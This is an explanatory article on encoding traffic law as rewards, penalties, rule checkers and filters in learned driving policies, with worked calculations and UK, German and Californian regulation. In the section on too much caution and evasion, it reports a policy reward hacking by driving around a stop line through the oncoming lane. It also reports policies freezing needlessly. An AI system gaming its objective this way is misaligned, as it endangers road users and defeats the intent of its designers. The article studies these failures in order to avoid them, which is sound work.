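# Traffic law as parameters in a learned driving policy, and how those parameters can distort driving

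## What a learned driving policy is, and where a rule can enter it

A driving policy is the function that decides, several times a second, what a self-driving car does next, such as holding its speed, braking or steering round something. It maps the scene around the car to the next action, or to a path for the next few seconds. In a learned driving policy, the function is a neural network, and training adjusts the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Older systems followed instructions that engineers wrote by hand. Traffic law usually reaches the network as numbers too. For example, engineers set a penalty in training for running a red light, or a small bonus for keeping to the middle of the lane. These penalties and bonuses can produce a car that drives lawfully, but they can also produce one that never pulls out or one that earns its bonus while breaking the rule.

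### What goes in and what comes out

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a compact example of a learned driving policy, built at Apple. The team trained it by self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow, where copies of the policy drive all the vehicles. The network receives the car's own speed, steering angle and distance from the lane centre. It also receives the nearby lanes, road edges, stop lines and traffic lights, the position, size and speed of nearby vehicles, and the next points on the route. It does not receive the other drivers' goals. It outputs one of twelve actions, each combining one of four changes in forward acceleration with one of three changes in sideways acceleration.

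Other policies take raw camera images as input. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) train one that outputs a planned path, a sequence of future positions and headings. A simple controller follows the first part of the path, and then the policy plans again. A second program can check each planned path against traffic law before the car follows it.

### Copying drivers, or maximising reward

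The most common way to train a policy is imitation, in which engineers record human driving and adjust the network until its output matches what the human did. Rowe and colleagues and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, both describe it as the dominant method. Its known weakness is that recordings contain mostly ordinary driving. A small error takes the car to a position that no recorded driver was in, the network's next output is worse, and the errors compound. Imitation also has no obvious place for a traffic rule, so the policy learns whatever mixture of lawful and unlawful driving the recorded drivers showed.

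Reinforcement learning trains a policy without examples. The policy acts in a simulator, and after each step a program returns a number, the reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. It tries to maximise the sum of rewards over time, so the policy may take an action that lowers its reward now if that leads to a larger gain later. Here engineers can represent the law directly by adding a term for it to the reward. If they leave the term out, the policy has no direct incentive to learn the rule. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, set no penalty at stop signs because their map of the Estonian city of Tartu did not distinguish them from give-way signs. In later tests, their policy stopped at stop signs only when another vehicle was approaching.

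Training makes later rewards count for less by multiplying each reward by a discount factor, a number just below 1, for every time step of delay. With a factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Waiting therefore reduces the value of the rewards that follow, even when nothing bad happens during the wait. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues were concerned that a long enough red light could make it worthwhile for the policy to run the light and take the penalty, so they kept red lights in training to ten seconds or less. They report that the policy went on to cope with much longer ones.

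In practice, developers mix imitation and reinforcement learning. Rowe and colleagues first train a "teacher" by reinforcement learning on simplified data, then train the camera-based policy to copy the teacher, without using any human driving. The robotaxi company Waymo used to rely heavily on recorded manual driving, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). It now also trains its driver by reinforcement learning in simulation, where a separate model called the Critic evaluates the driving.

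### A van, a solid line and six places to put a rule

Suppose a delivery van has stopped on a two-lane British road, blocking the lane for a car behind it. A double white line, solid on the car's side, separates this lane from the oncoming one. The van driver has gone into a building and may be back in one minute or twenty.

Rule 129 of the Highway Code, reproduced in *Lines and lane markings on the road*, generally forbids crossing such a line but lets a driver cross it "if necessary, provided the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle". So the lawful move is to wait for a gap, cross the line, pass the van and come back. A program that contains only the general prohibition omits the exception that applies here, and translating such exceptions from legal text into code is itself a problem.

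The simplest way to put the rule into the policy is a penalty weight. Whenever the car crosses the solid line in training, the reward drops by a set amount, and the policy learns to cross only if the reward to be gained beyond the van is larger than the penalty. In the reward that Sisask and colleagues use, reaching a point on the route adds 0.25 and crossing a red light subtracts between 0 and 1, depending on the weight. Such weights rarely come from any principle. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, asked researchers how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight teams that answered had tuned them by trial and error.

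A region term depends on where the car is and typically applies at every time step. Among the published rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed, some favoured staying near the lane centre and others discouraged any overlap with the oncoming lane. They object that these terms describe how good driving usually looks, and that it is often easy to invent a scene in which the terms discourage good driving. In the van example, the penalty accumulates for as long as the car is on the wrong side of the line, so a slow, careful pass incurs a larger penalty than a fast one.

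Engineers can also make the weight an input to the network. In this method, called reward conditioning, each simulated driver trains with its own set of weights, which the network receives along with the scene. An engineer can later change the weights without retraining the network. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that lowering the red-light weight made their policy more willing to run red lights. When it meets the van, the same network might wait at one weight and pass at another.

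An attention bias acts inside the network. Many current policies, including one of the two that Sisask and colleagues trained, are Transformers, which compute scores for how much each element of the scene should influence the processing of the others. An engineer can add a number to some of these scores so that, for example, the solid line has more influence than the parked cars. This changes which information shapes the decision, but it does not penalize crossing the line. A policy could use the extra information about the line to cross it more precisely.

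Constrained training and rulebooks both avoid a fixed penalty weight. In constrained training, the engineer sets a limit on rule-breaking, such as one unlawful crossing in so many thousand kilometres, and the training process raises or lowers the penalty weight, now called a multiplier, until the policy stays within the limit. A rulebook ranks the rules by priority and compares possible paths by that ranking. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks collision avoidance first, the solid line second and the dashed line third. In one of its simulated scenes, the planner stops the car because the rules about keeping up speed rank below the rule against changing lanes. The same ranking would keep the car behind the van until the van left, unless someone had written an exception into it.

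Finally, a filter can veto an action after the policy has chosen it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's filter, a separate onboard system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". A filter can catch mistakes regardless of how they arose in training, but it cannot propose an alternative. If it rejects every route past the van, the car stays where it is.

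### Too much caution, and evasion

Any of these methods can lead to two opposite failures, one of which is excessive caution. If every way forward scores worse than standing still, the car stays stopped behind the van on an empty road for as long as the van is there. Cautious drivers more often show milder versions of this, such as creeping out and stopping again, or letting one good gap after another go by.

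The other failure is evasion, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose the program penalizes only crossing the painted line. The car can then mount the pavement on the left to squeeze past the van, and the program will record no violation.

Sisask and colleagues saw both problems in the same experiments. Their policy got stuck in 17 per cent of test scenarios. In some of these, it pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it, both braked, and neither then gave way, much as in the van scene. The researchers do not trace these standstills to a rule penalty, and they suspect that others, in tight bends, came from road shapes the policy had not encountered in training. The evasion is a clearer case of a penalty distorting driving. The simulator penalised the policy for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction, so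 the policy sometimes swung into the oncoming lane and drove around it. The researchers attributed about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected to this manoeuvre.

The sensible way to decide whether either behaviour is a failure is to compare it with what a competent, law-abiding driver would do in the same place. Regulators are moving towards a similar standard. The British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, proposes that self-driving cars be as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The department considers this a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. UN News (2026) reports a similar requirement in a United Nations regulation on automated driving. Driving cautiously does not automatically meet such a standard. One respondent told the department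 that if automated cars seemed too cautious, the people around them might drive more aggressively.

A competent driver behind the van stops, looks, and goes when the road is clear. This may mean waiting thirty seconds for a bus to come through, but the driver would not drive along the pavement or wait ten minutes when nothing is coming.

### How researchers test a policy

Most of the evidence on these failures comes from simulators, programs that model a stretch of road and move every vehicle on it forward step by step. An offline test, also called open-loop, is simpler. It feeds the policy a recorded scene and compares the output with what the human driver did, but the output doesn't affect the rest of the scene. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, points out that they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction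 with other drivers or recovery from a mistake. An offline test could show that a policy failed to pull out when the human did, but not that it froze, because the recording continues past the van regardless. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what happens next, so a car that freezes is still behind the van when the test ends.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven driving systems and found no significant relation between how closely a system matched human paths offline and how well it drove in closed loop. Offline scores that check for collisions, staying on the road and progress predicted closed-loop performance much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems, though that is a small sample and the rankings did not always match. SafeDrive, the system with the best collision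 score, came third offline and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, which brought penalties for driving slowly and running out of time.

Closed-loop scores also need careful interpretation, because they depend on their own weights. Under one common scoring protocol that Wang and colleagues describe, running a red light and driving too slowly each multiply the score by 0.70. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that another benchmark, nuPlan, ignores red-light violations. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that across eight models, the comfort score in Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark, had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent standing still, so a car stuck behind a van would have scored well for comfort.

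A good closed-loop result is thus evidence about driving in one simulator, under one scoring scheme, among simulated drivers who may not behave like real ones. In *DriveE2E* (2025), for example, the other vehicles replay recorded paths, so an oncoming car will not slow down for a policy that pulls out round the van. Records from public roads involve real traffic, but they usually omit the weights and limits inside the car. Without those, a reader can see that a car froze but not which number, if any, caused it.

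## Turning the text of traffic law into something a computer can score

A program can score compliance with a traffic rule only after someone has decided exactly what counts as breaking it. That decision is quick for some rules, but lawyers still disagree about others.

Red lights are among the easier rules to score. Rule 109 in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* requires drivers to obey all traffic light signals. A program needs only the colour of the light and the positions of the car and the stop line to return a yes or a no. Speed limits work the same way. Even for these rules, the program has to get the geometry right, as shown by the simulated cars that drove around the end of a stop line.

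Other provisions are open standards, which describe good driving in general terms. Rule 144 forbids driving "without due care and attention". Rule 125 advises drivers to slow down for bends, pedestrians, bad weather and darkness, but gives no figures. A court can judge afterwards whether a driver met such a standard, but an engineer who wants to score it has to choose the figures before the car sets off.

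Many exact rules also have exceptions, and the exceptions are often open standards. For example, a car may cross the solid line to pass the stopped van only "if necessary". Rule 145 forbids driving on the pavement except to reach property lawfully or in an emergency, so driving on it to pass the van is unlawful. Some exceptions come from a different rule. Rule 105 requires drivers to obey a police officer's signals, so an officer who waves traffic through a red light overrides the light, although neither Rule 105 nor the red-light rule mentions the other. A program that contains only the red-light rule would record a violation when the car obeyed the officer.

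*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) uses a formal language that can represent such overrides. The language separates strict rules from defeasible rules, which can have exceptions. A strict rule always overrides a defeasible rule that conflicts with it, and an engineer can state that one defeasible rule overrides another. If two defeasible rules conflict and nobody has stated which takes priority, the program has no single answer about whether the action is permissible. Tummala and Inclezan regard this as a flaw in how the rules were written. In their small traffic example, the ban on crossing at red is strict. To allow for the police officer, an engineer would have to make the ban defeasible or write the officer into its conditions.

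### What the law requires, and who answers for it

Laws on automated vehicles combine exact rules with open standards, and they shift responsibility away from the person in the car. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State can authorise a car to drive itself if it can do so "safely and legally". "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A car can therefore pass the test even if it might sometimes break the law, although a single infraction is grounds for suspending or withdrawing the authorisation. An infraction is anything that would be an offence, or would lead to a penalty charge, if a person had been in control. Because a car has no state of mind, the Act assumes that nobody can prove anything about what that imaginary driver was thinking.

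"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, which the Secretary of State judges with the help of a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's draft statement contains ten principles. Principle 1 is that self-driving vehicles should follow "traffic laws and the Highway Code", and others cover hazards, weather, predictable behaviour and emergency services. The department considered a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it, partly because British deployments will not soon produce enough data to test it. The draft therefore gives engineers a description of careful and competent driving, but no numbers to put into a reward.

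The British scheme holds an "authorised self-driving entity" responsible for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems during the journey. A person who sits ready to take over does not commit an offence because of how the car drives itself. That protection generally ends once the car has signalled the person to take control and the time to do so has run out.

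The authorisation scheme was not yet in force in June 2026. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government would lay the final principles before it in 2027. The Act's separate permit system for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*.

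Germany passed its law on driverless cars in 2021. Rödl & Partner's *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, which discusses the draft, explains that a "technical supervisor" takes the driver's place and can interact with the car from a control centre. The car may drive itself only within an approved operating area. Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act requires the car to follow the traffic rules addressed to drivers and to have a system for avoiding accidents. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a minimal-risk state, usually by stopping somewhere safe, and notify the supervisor, who can then approve a manoeuvre. The law places duties on the supervisor, the vehicle's keeper and the manufacturer. It can therefore require the car behind the van to stand still until the supervisor approves a way past. If the car's coded rules leave out an exception that lets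 human drivers pass an obstruction, the car would stop and call for help at every such obstruction.

California's current rules, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), focus on individual violations and on the manufacturer. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that police can cite a company for moving violations by its cars. Since 1 July 2026, officers who observe an alleged violation have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, and according to Inside Global Tech the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. A manufacturer that does not forward the notice to the DMV in time can lose its permit, as California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026) warns. This kind of enforcement suits exact rules, because an officer can more easily see a car run a red light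 than drive with slightly too little care. The regulations also let local emergency officials send electronic orders that clear automated vehicles out of an area. Such an order is an override, much like a police officer's signal, but it arrives as data, so the car does not have to interpret a gesture.

British lawyers have considered putting the rules into digital form. A chapter by the Scottish Law Commission on adapting road rules discusses collaboration on a "digital highway code" and whether automated vehicles should mount the pavement. The British law commissions later recommended that the UK government set up a forum on how traffic laws and the Highway Code should apply to automated driving. Researchers who want the Code in executable form still have to translate it themselves.

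### The Highway Code as three checks

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule checker that covers a small part of traffic law: safe speed, following distance and giving way. The team, from the University of Surrey and George Washington University, used the checker's scores to train a driving policy on simulator data.

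They first listed the facts about a scene on which the selected provisions depend. They turned each fact into a predicate, a statement that is either true or false, such as "the road is wet" or "a pedestrian is waiting to cross." A vision-language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and replies in text, then uses the car's front-camera image to determine whether each predicate is true. The prompt defines each predicate and requires consistent answers, so the model cannot label the road both wet and dry. Numbers such as the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle in front come from separate measurements.

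PyReason, a logic program, uses the predicates to determine which checks apply and how strict they should be. The checker then takes a candidate action (a throttle and steering setting) and calculates where the car would be and how fast it would be going a short time later. Because this calculation leaves out tyre slip, rain does not change the car's predicted motion, although it does make the checks stricter.

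Every step after the image depends on the predicates. If the vision-language model misses a pedestrian at a crossing, the giving-way check never activates, and the checker records no violation when the car drives through.

For speed, Dagda and colleagues set a separate limit for each of four circumstances and take the lowest:

desired speed = min(layout limit, road-user limit, weather limit, visibility limit)

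The action fails if the car's speed would exceed this value. The researchers chose the limits themselves, taking from the Code only the idea of slowing down in each circumstance.

For following distance, they take the base stopping distance in normal conditions and multiply it by the largest of four risk factors:

required distance = base distance × max(traffic factor, visibility factor, road factor, vehicle factor)

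The action fails if it would leave a smaller gap. Because only the largest factor counts, rain and fog together require no more space than the worse of the two alone. Multiplying all the factors would account for both, but the required gap would grow quickly. With hypothetical factors of 2, 1.5 and 1.5, the car would need 4.5 times its normal distance, and in town other cars would keep filling the gap.

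The choice of base distance is a judgement too, because Rule 126 gives two different following distances. Drivers should never get closer than the overall stopping distance, and should leave at least a two-second gap on high-speed roads. At 70 mph, a car covers about 63 metres in two seconds, but the Code's typical stopping distance is 96 metres. A driver who leaves exactly two seconds at that speed would therefore fail a checker based on stopping distance, despite meeting the two-second rule.

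The giving-way check covers three situations. The car has to yield to pedestrians crossing, or waiting to cross, a road it is turning into or out of; to pedestrians at zebra crossings, and pedestrians and cyclists at parallel crossings; and to pedestrians at a light-controlled crossing when the car's light is red. In each case the checker tests whether the candidate action begins the required deceleration. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that the car gives way, because if the required deceleration is small, the car could brake lightly and still cross in front of the pedestrian.

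All three checks favour going slower, and none of them covers needless waiting. A stationary car, for example, cannot exceed the desired speed. Dagda and colleagues also do not reward finishing the journey, so the incentive to keep moving has to come from the penalty they subtract for departing from the action of an expert driver, here an automated agent in the simulator.

### A wet road, worked through

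Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph in the rain on a street with a 30 mph limit. It is 35 metres behind another car travelling at the same speed, and there are no pedestrians nearby. The Highway Code gives a typical stopping distance of 23 metres at 30 mph, and its section *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)* gives stopping distances in the wet as at least double those on a dry road. All other figures in this example are invented.

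Suppose the speed limit is 30 mph for the road layout, 30 for other road users, 25 for the weather and 28 for visibility. The lowest limit applies, so a car travelling at 30 mph is going 5 mph too fast. Suppose also that the distance factors are 1 for traffic, 1.2 for visibility, 2 for the wet road and 1 for the vehicle. The largest factor applies, so the car needs 46 metres and is 11 metres short. On a dry, clear day, the same driving would pass both checks.

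The checker scores each action +1 for every check it passes and −1 for every check it fails, leaving out checks that do not apply. The rule reward is the average of these scores plus 0.05 times the share of applicable checks that the action passes. If the car holds its speed, it fails both checks that apply, so its rule reward is −1.

Now suppose the car brakes gently instead, slowing by 2 metres per second every second, and the checker evaluates the car's state half a second ahead. By then the car has slowed to about 27.8 mph and the gap has grown by 25 centimetres. These are improvements, but the car still fails both checks, so its rule reward is again −1. To pass the speed check within half a second, the car would have to brake more than twice as hard. It would then pass one of the two checks, and its rule reward would rise to 0.025.

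The yes-or-no score therefore favours sharp braking on a wet road and gives gentle braking no credit, although Rule 117 describes braking "early and lightly" as safest. The penalty for departing from the expert's action may counteract this if the expert would have braked gently. Looking further ahead would also help, since gentle braking would then have time to bring the speed below the limit.

### Advice and legal duty at the same price

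The scores also don't distinguish between legal requirements and advice, as the Highway Code does throughout. Its *Introduction* explains that breaking a rule containing MUST or MUST NOT is an offence, while rules with "should" or "do not" are advice. Ignoring advice does not in itself lead to prosecution, but a court can use it as evidence when deciding whether a driver is liable.

MUST and should often appear together. Under Rule H2, a driver MUST give way to a pedestrian on a zebra crossing and should give way to one waiting at the kerb. Dagda and colleagues combine both situations in one check and give −1 for failing either. Driving slightly too close to the car in front, contrary to the advice in Rule 126, also scores −1. The scores therefore cannot reflect that failing to give way to a pedestrian on a crossing is worse than following at 45 metres when the formula requires 46.

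Averaging the checks also distorts the reward. Failing one check lowers the rule reward by about 1.03 when two checks are active, but by only about 0.68 when three are. The penalty for driving through a zebra crossing is therefore smaller when a car ahead activates the distance check. The penalty for departing from the expert's action stays the same, so the balance shifts toward copying the expert and away from obeying the rule, for a reason unrelated to the pedestrian.

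Under the 2024 Act, only offences and penalty charges count as traffic infractions. There is a case for treating advice and duty alike, since the British government's draft Principle 1 mentions traffic laws and the Highway Code together, and a car that obeyed every legal duty but ignored all the advice would be dangerous. But whether departing from advice is bad enough to amount to careless driving, and so to an offence, depends on the circumstances, which a fixed score of −1 doesn't take into account.

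With only three checks, all of which favour slowing down, the policy seldom has to break one rule to keep another. A larger set would create such conflicts. Suppose a cyclist is riding at 12 mph beside a solid white line. Crossing the line to overtake is illegal, because the exception in Rule 129 covers cyclists only up to 10 mph. Squeezing past inside the lane goes against the Code's advice to leave at least 1.5 metres. If both score −1, a policy that overtakes gets the same penalty either way. Penalising the illegal crossing more heavily would push the policy towards squeezing past, which may well be more dangerous for the cyclist. A careful driver would do neither and stay behind the cyclist.

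Tummala and Inclezan grade their penalties from one to three points. Rolling over a stop sign costs two points, and driving on while pedestrians are crossing costs three. The penalty for speeding rises with the amount over the limit. They chose the scale to illustrate the method and would leave the real values to experts in ethics and traffic regulation. Their example also shows how easily an encoding can soften the law, because it has no penalty for exceeding a limit by up to 5 mph. Many drivers would recognise that tolerance, but it in effect raises the legal limit slightly.

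### Measuring the distance from a violation

Temporal logic offers a more precise way of writing rules that depend on time. It adds operators such as "always" and "at some point in the past" to ordinary logical statements. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, use a version called signal temporal logic, which applies to quantities that change continuously, such as speed and distance. One of their rules, drawn from German traffic regulations, concerns the distance to the vehicle in front. In simplified form it is:

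always (same lane AND in front AND NOT a recent cut-in → gap ≥ safe distance)

The arrow means "implies". At every moment, if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and has not just cut in, the car must keep a safe distance from it. After a cut-in, the car has a set time to restore that distance. The formula includes this exception, so a car does not break the rule as soon as another vehicle swerves in front of it.

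Signal temporal logic also assigns each rule a robustness value, which measures how far the driving is from breaking the rule, or how badly it has broken it. For the distance rule, over the period when its conditions hold, the value is:

robustness = the smallest value of (gap − safe distance)

The result is positive if the car kept the rule throughout and negative if it broke the rule at some point. In the wet-road example, where the safe distance is 46 metres, the car's margin starts at −11 metres and rises to −10.75 after half a second of gentle braking. The margin on speed improves more visibly, from −5 mph to about −2.8. A reward based on these margins would increase with the gentle braking, which left the yes-or-no score unchanged.

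It would do so only if the training program recalculated the margin at each step. If the program evaluated the rule over the whole half second instead, "always" would return the margin at the worst moment, which is the start, so the value would be −11 metres whether or not the car braked.

Huang and colleagues give another reason to score compliance by degree. Yes-or-no scoring makes no allowance for reasonable deviations, such as briefly exceeding the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. A robustness value at least penalizes a brief, slight excess less than a large one, but it does not establish that the deviation was justified, so someone still has to write the exception.

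A precise formula can also fail to match the law. For a no-overtaking sign, Huang and colleagues require the car to be in the rightmost lane, "for maximum compliance". This is simpler to check than overtaking but stricter than the sign, because a car can be in the left lane without overtaking anyone. They also omitted some exceptions to a rule that restricts driving faster than the traffic to the left, because the dataset had few of the lane markings and ramps those exceptions depend on.

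The no-overtaking rule also shows that a car can have a good score even when a violation is already hard to avoid. Suppose the car is passing a long lorry on a two-lane road as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. It breaks no rule until it reaches the sign, but by the time the violation falls within the few seconds that the planner considers, there may be no room to finish overtaking or to drop back behind the lorry. Huang and colleagues therefore train a network to predict future robustness, so that the car can move over earlier.

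As a reward, robustness keeps increasing after the car has satisfied the rule. A gap of 46 metres is enough to comply, but a gap of 100 metres scores higher. A policy that maximises the value would leave a longer gap than the law requires, and on a busy road this would encourage other drivers to cut in. Capping the reward at a small positive margin removes this incentive but adds another parameter to choose.

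Combining rules requires another choice. Robustness is measured in metres for following distance and in miles per hour for speed, and the standard way to score two rules together is to take the lower value. In the wet-road example, the combined score would be the car's −11 for distance, and its −5 for speed would have no effect. If speed were measured in metres per hour, its margin would be about −8,000 and would set the combined score instead. An engineer therefore has to put both margins on a common scale before comparing them, and the choice of scale determines how many metres of missing gap count the same as one mile per hour of excess speed.

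## What theory says about fixed penalties

A fixed penalty weight also sets how much progress on the journey offsets breaking a rule. The short calculations below illustrate when this trade-off makes a policy break the rule and when it makes the policy stand still. Their numbers are invented unless a named work supplies them, and they assume a policy that maximises its reward perfectly, which real policies only approximate.

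### When standing still scores best

Suppose a car is waiting to cross a busy road. Crossing safely earns a reward G, a collision costs C, and the probability of a collision is p. Standing still earns nothing. On average, setting off earns:

(1 − p) × G − p × C

This is more than zero only if:

p < G / (G + C)

With G = 1 and C = 3, the car goes whenever the risk of a collision is below 25 per cent, which is reckless. With C = 99, it goes only if the risk is below 1 per cent. That threshold is still far too high for a real road, but it can already stop the car from ever going. If the sensors are imperfect and the policy's estimate of the risk never drops below 2 per cent, even when the road is clear, then waiting always maximises the reward and the car never leaves the junction.

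The usual remedy is to charge the car for standing still. If staying put costs K, the threshold becomes:

p < (G + K) / (G + C)

With C = 99, a charge of 1 raises the threshold from 1 to 2 per cent, and a charge of 4 raises it to 5 per cent. A charge slightly above 1 would therefore get the frozen car moving, but the charge also applies to a car that has a good reason to wait. Suppose the charge for standing still is 0.05 per second and a safer gap will arrive in ten seconds. Going now avoids 0.5 in charges, so the car goes now if the extra risk is less than 0.5 / (G + C), or half a percentage point. Over a thousand such crossings, that could mean five more collisions to save ten seconds each time.

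Knox and colleagues reproduce a published reward for crossing intersections that shows the size of this effect. It gives 1 for getting across, subtracts 10 for a collision and subtracts 0.01 for every fifth of a second. They assume a crossing takes four seconds. A successful crossing then scores 0.8, a collision halfway scores −10.1, and standing still until the 20-second time limit scores −1. By the formula above, setting off has a higher expected score than standing still whenever the collision risk is below 16.5 per cent. If standing still scored 0, the threshold would be about 7 per cent.

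The same project allowed 60 seconds at intersections where something blocked the car's view. Standing still for the whole minute would incur a penalty of 3, and if the crossing still took four seconds, the threshold would rise to about 35 per cent. Maximising the reward would thus mean accepting up to twice the risk at the intersections where the car can see least.

### How long a red light can last

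Waiting has a second cost, which comes from the discount factor. Suppose a car is at a red light, and the rewards beyond it, discounted and added up, come to V. If the policy runs the light, it gets V minus the penalty weight. If it waits T time steps, it gets V × discount^T. So it waits only if:

penalty weight > V × (1 − discount^T)

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained their policy with a discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds. A ten-second light lasts about 33 steps, so with V = 2 the policy waits if the red-light penalty has a weight above roughly 0.065. A two-minute light lasts 400 steps, and the weight must exceed about 0.66. With a weight of 0.5, the policy would wait at lights shorter than about 86 seconds and run longer ones. This calculation leaves out cross traffic, so it applies to an empty junction, where only the red-light penalty gives the policy a reason to wait.

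The team's ten-second cap on red lights in training shortens the policy's expected wait, because training only on short lights gives it no basis for treating the next one as long.

The threshold also depends on V, which is unrelated to traffic law. In the team's reward, each waypoint and the final destination are worth 1, so a car with more of its route ahead loses more by waiting. With a weight of 0.5 and V = 4, the policy runs any light with an expected wait of more than 40 seconds. With V = 1, the threshold is 208 seconds. So the same car could run a 90-second light early in its journey but obey an identical one near the end.

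The length of a time step also matters. With steps of 0.1 seconds and the same discount factor, a two-minute light lasts 1,200 steps and needs a weight of 1.40. An engineer who shortened the time step and changed nothing else would greatly reduce how long the car will wait at a light. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive. The other nine did not give enough information to work out how long the car would wait.

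The two obvious repairs both have drawbacks. The first is to set the weight above the largest possible V, because the threshold can never exceed V. The policy then obeys every red light, so the car would wait forever at one that is stuck on red.

The second repair is to stop discounting. Knox and colleagues regard this as the correct way to score a drive that has an end, although nearly all the papers they reviewed discount future reward because it helps training. Without a discount, arriving in an hour is worth as much as arriving now, so engineers need another way to make the policy hurry, such as a penalty for each second of driving time. But running a red light avoids the time penalty for the whole wait, and that saving grows without limit as the wait gets longer. However large the fixed penalty for running the light, a long enough wait will outweigh it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues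 switch off their small time penalty whenever the car is stationary, which makes the policy more willing to wait at lights and junctions but also means the time penalty does nothing to get a frozen car moving.

### One weight for the van and the queue

The stopped van adds a region term to the sum. Suppose the rest of the journey is worth V = 1 and passing the van takes five seconds in the oncoming lane, or 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. The discount factor is 0.999, and we can ignore the small effect of discounting during the pass.

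If each step in the oncoming lane carries a penalty of 0.05, the total penalty for passing is 2.5, which is more than the reward for the rest of the journey. Passing scores −1.5 and waiting forever scores 0, so the car stays behind the van until the van leaves, even if the oncoming lane is empty all afternoon.

If the penalty is 0.01 per step, passing the van incurs a total penalty of 0.5 and leaves a net reward of 0.5. Waiting is better only if the van will leave before discounting has halved the value of the journey, which takes about 69 seconds. The car therefore waits if the van is expected to leave by then and otherwise passes it, which is roughly what a sensible driver would do.

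Instead of the van, the car might come up behind three cars waiting at temporary traffic lights. They also take five seconds to pass, and the lights will hold them for 90 seconds. The sum is the same, so the car unnecessarily crosses the solid line and heads towards the oncoming traffic that the lights are letting through.

No other single weight fixes this. The decision depends on the value of the journey, the time in the oncoming lane and the expected wait. Any two scenes that match on those quantities get the same decision, even if the law allows crossing the line in one and forbids it in the other. A weight can separate scenes that differ on them. A queue of ten cars might take 150 steps to pass, for a penalty of 1.5, so the car would stay behind it. But it would also stay for ever behind a broken-down lorry that took as long to pass.

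One published reward, reproduced by Knox and colleagues, came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 2 points times the change in the fraction of the car that overlaps the oncoming lane. A car loses 2 points by moving fully into that lane and regains them by moving back. Overtaking therefore carries no net penalty, however long it takes, even when the car passes a whole queue. A car that moved into the oncoming lane and stayed there for a kilometre would lose 2 points and gain 1,000.

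The other reward, from a system called CIRL, is calculated in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step, the car receives points equal to its speed in km/h and loses 100 if it overlaps the oncoming lane. The discount factor is 0.9 per step. A car passing the van at 20 km/h loses a net 80 points per step, or about 800 over five seconds after discounting. Driving on indefinitely at 60 km/h would be worth 600 points from the moment the car clears the van, but five seconds of discounting reduces that to about 3. Standing still earns 0, so the best policy under this reward never passes the van. Training may not find the best policy, and CIRL's trained policy may well have behaved differently.

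Some evidence suggests that trained policies respond to region terms this way. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave their policy a high weight for staying near the lane centre, it kept to its lane even where changing lanes would have brought it closer to its goal.

### Making the weight depend on the scene

The natural solution is to penalize crossing the line only when the exception doesn't apply. Passing the van then carries no penalty, while passing the queue still carries a penalty of 2.5. Constrained training, which adjusts the weight during training, would not achieve this by itself because the adjusted weight would still apply to both scenes.

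A scene-dependent weight can work, but it changes what the number does. In a simulator, the program that calculates the reward knows which vehicles are parked. The policy has to judge from what it can see. Let q be the probability, given what the policy sees, that the vehicle ahead is parked and the exception applies. The expected penalty for passing is then:

(1 − q) × 2.5

If the obstruction looks likely to stay for a very long time, waiting is worth almost nothing, and the policy passes whenever this penalty is below 1, which happens when q is above 60 per cent. If the weight is ten times larger, q has to be above 96 per cent. The weight now sets how probable it must be that the law allows the pass, which is a much better use for it than setting how much benefit justifies an offence. But a high weight can leave the car stuck again. If a van has its engine running and its brake lights on,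 the policy might never put the probability that it is parked as high as 96 per cent.

The condition must also be one the policy cannot bring about itself. Suppose the penalty no longer applied once the car had been stationary for 30 seconds. The policy could then stop behind any queue, wait 30 seconds and overtake without penalty.

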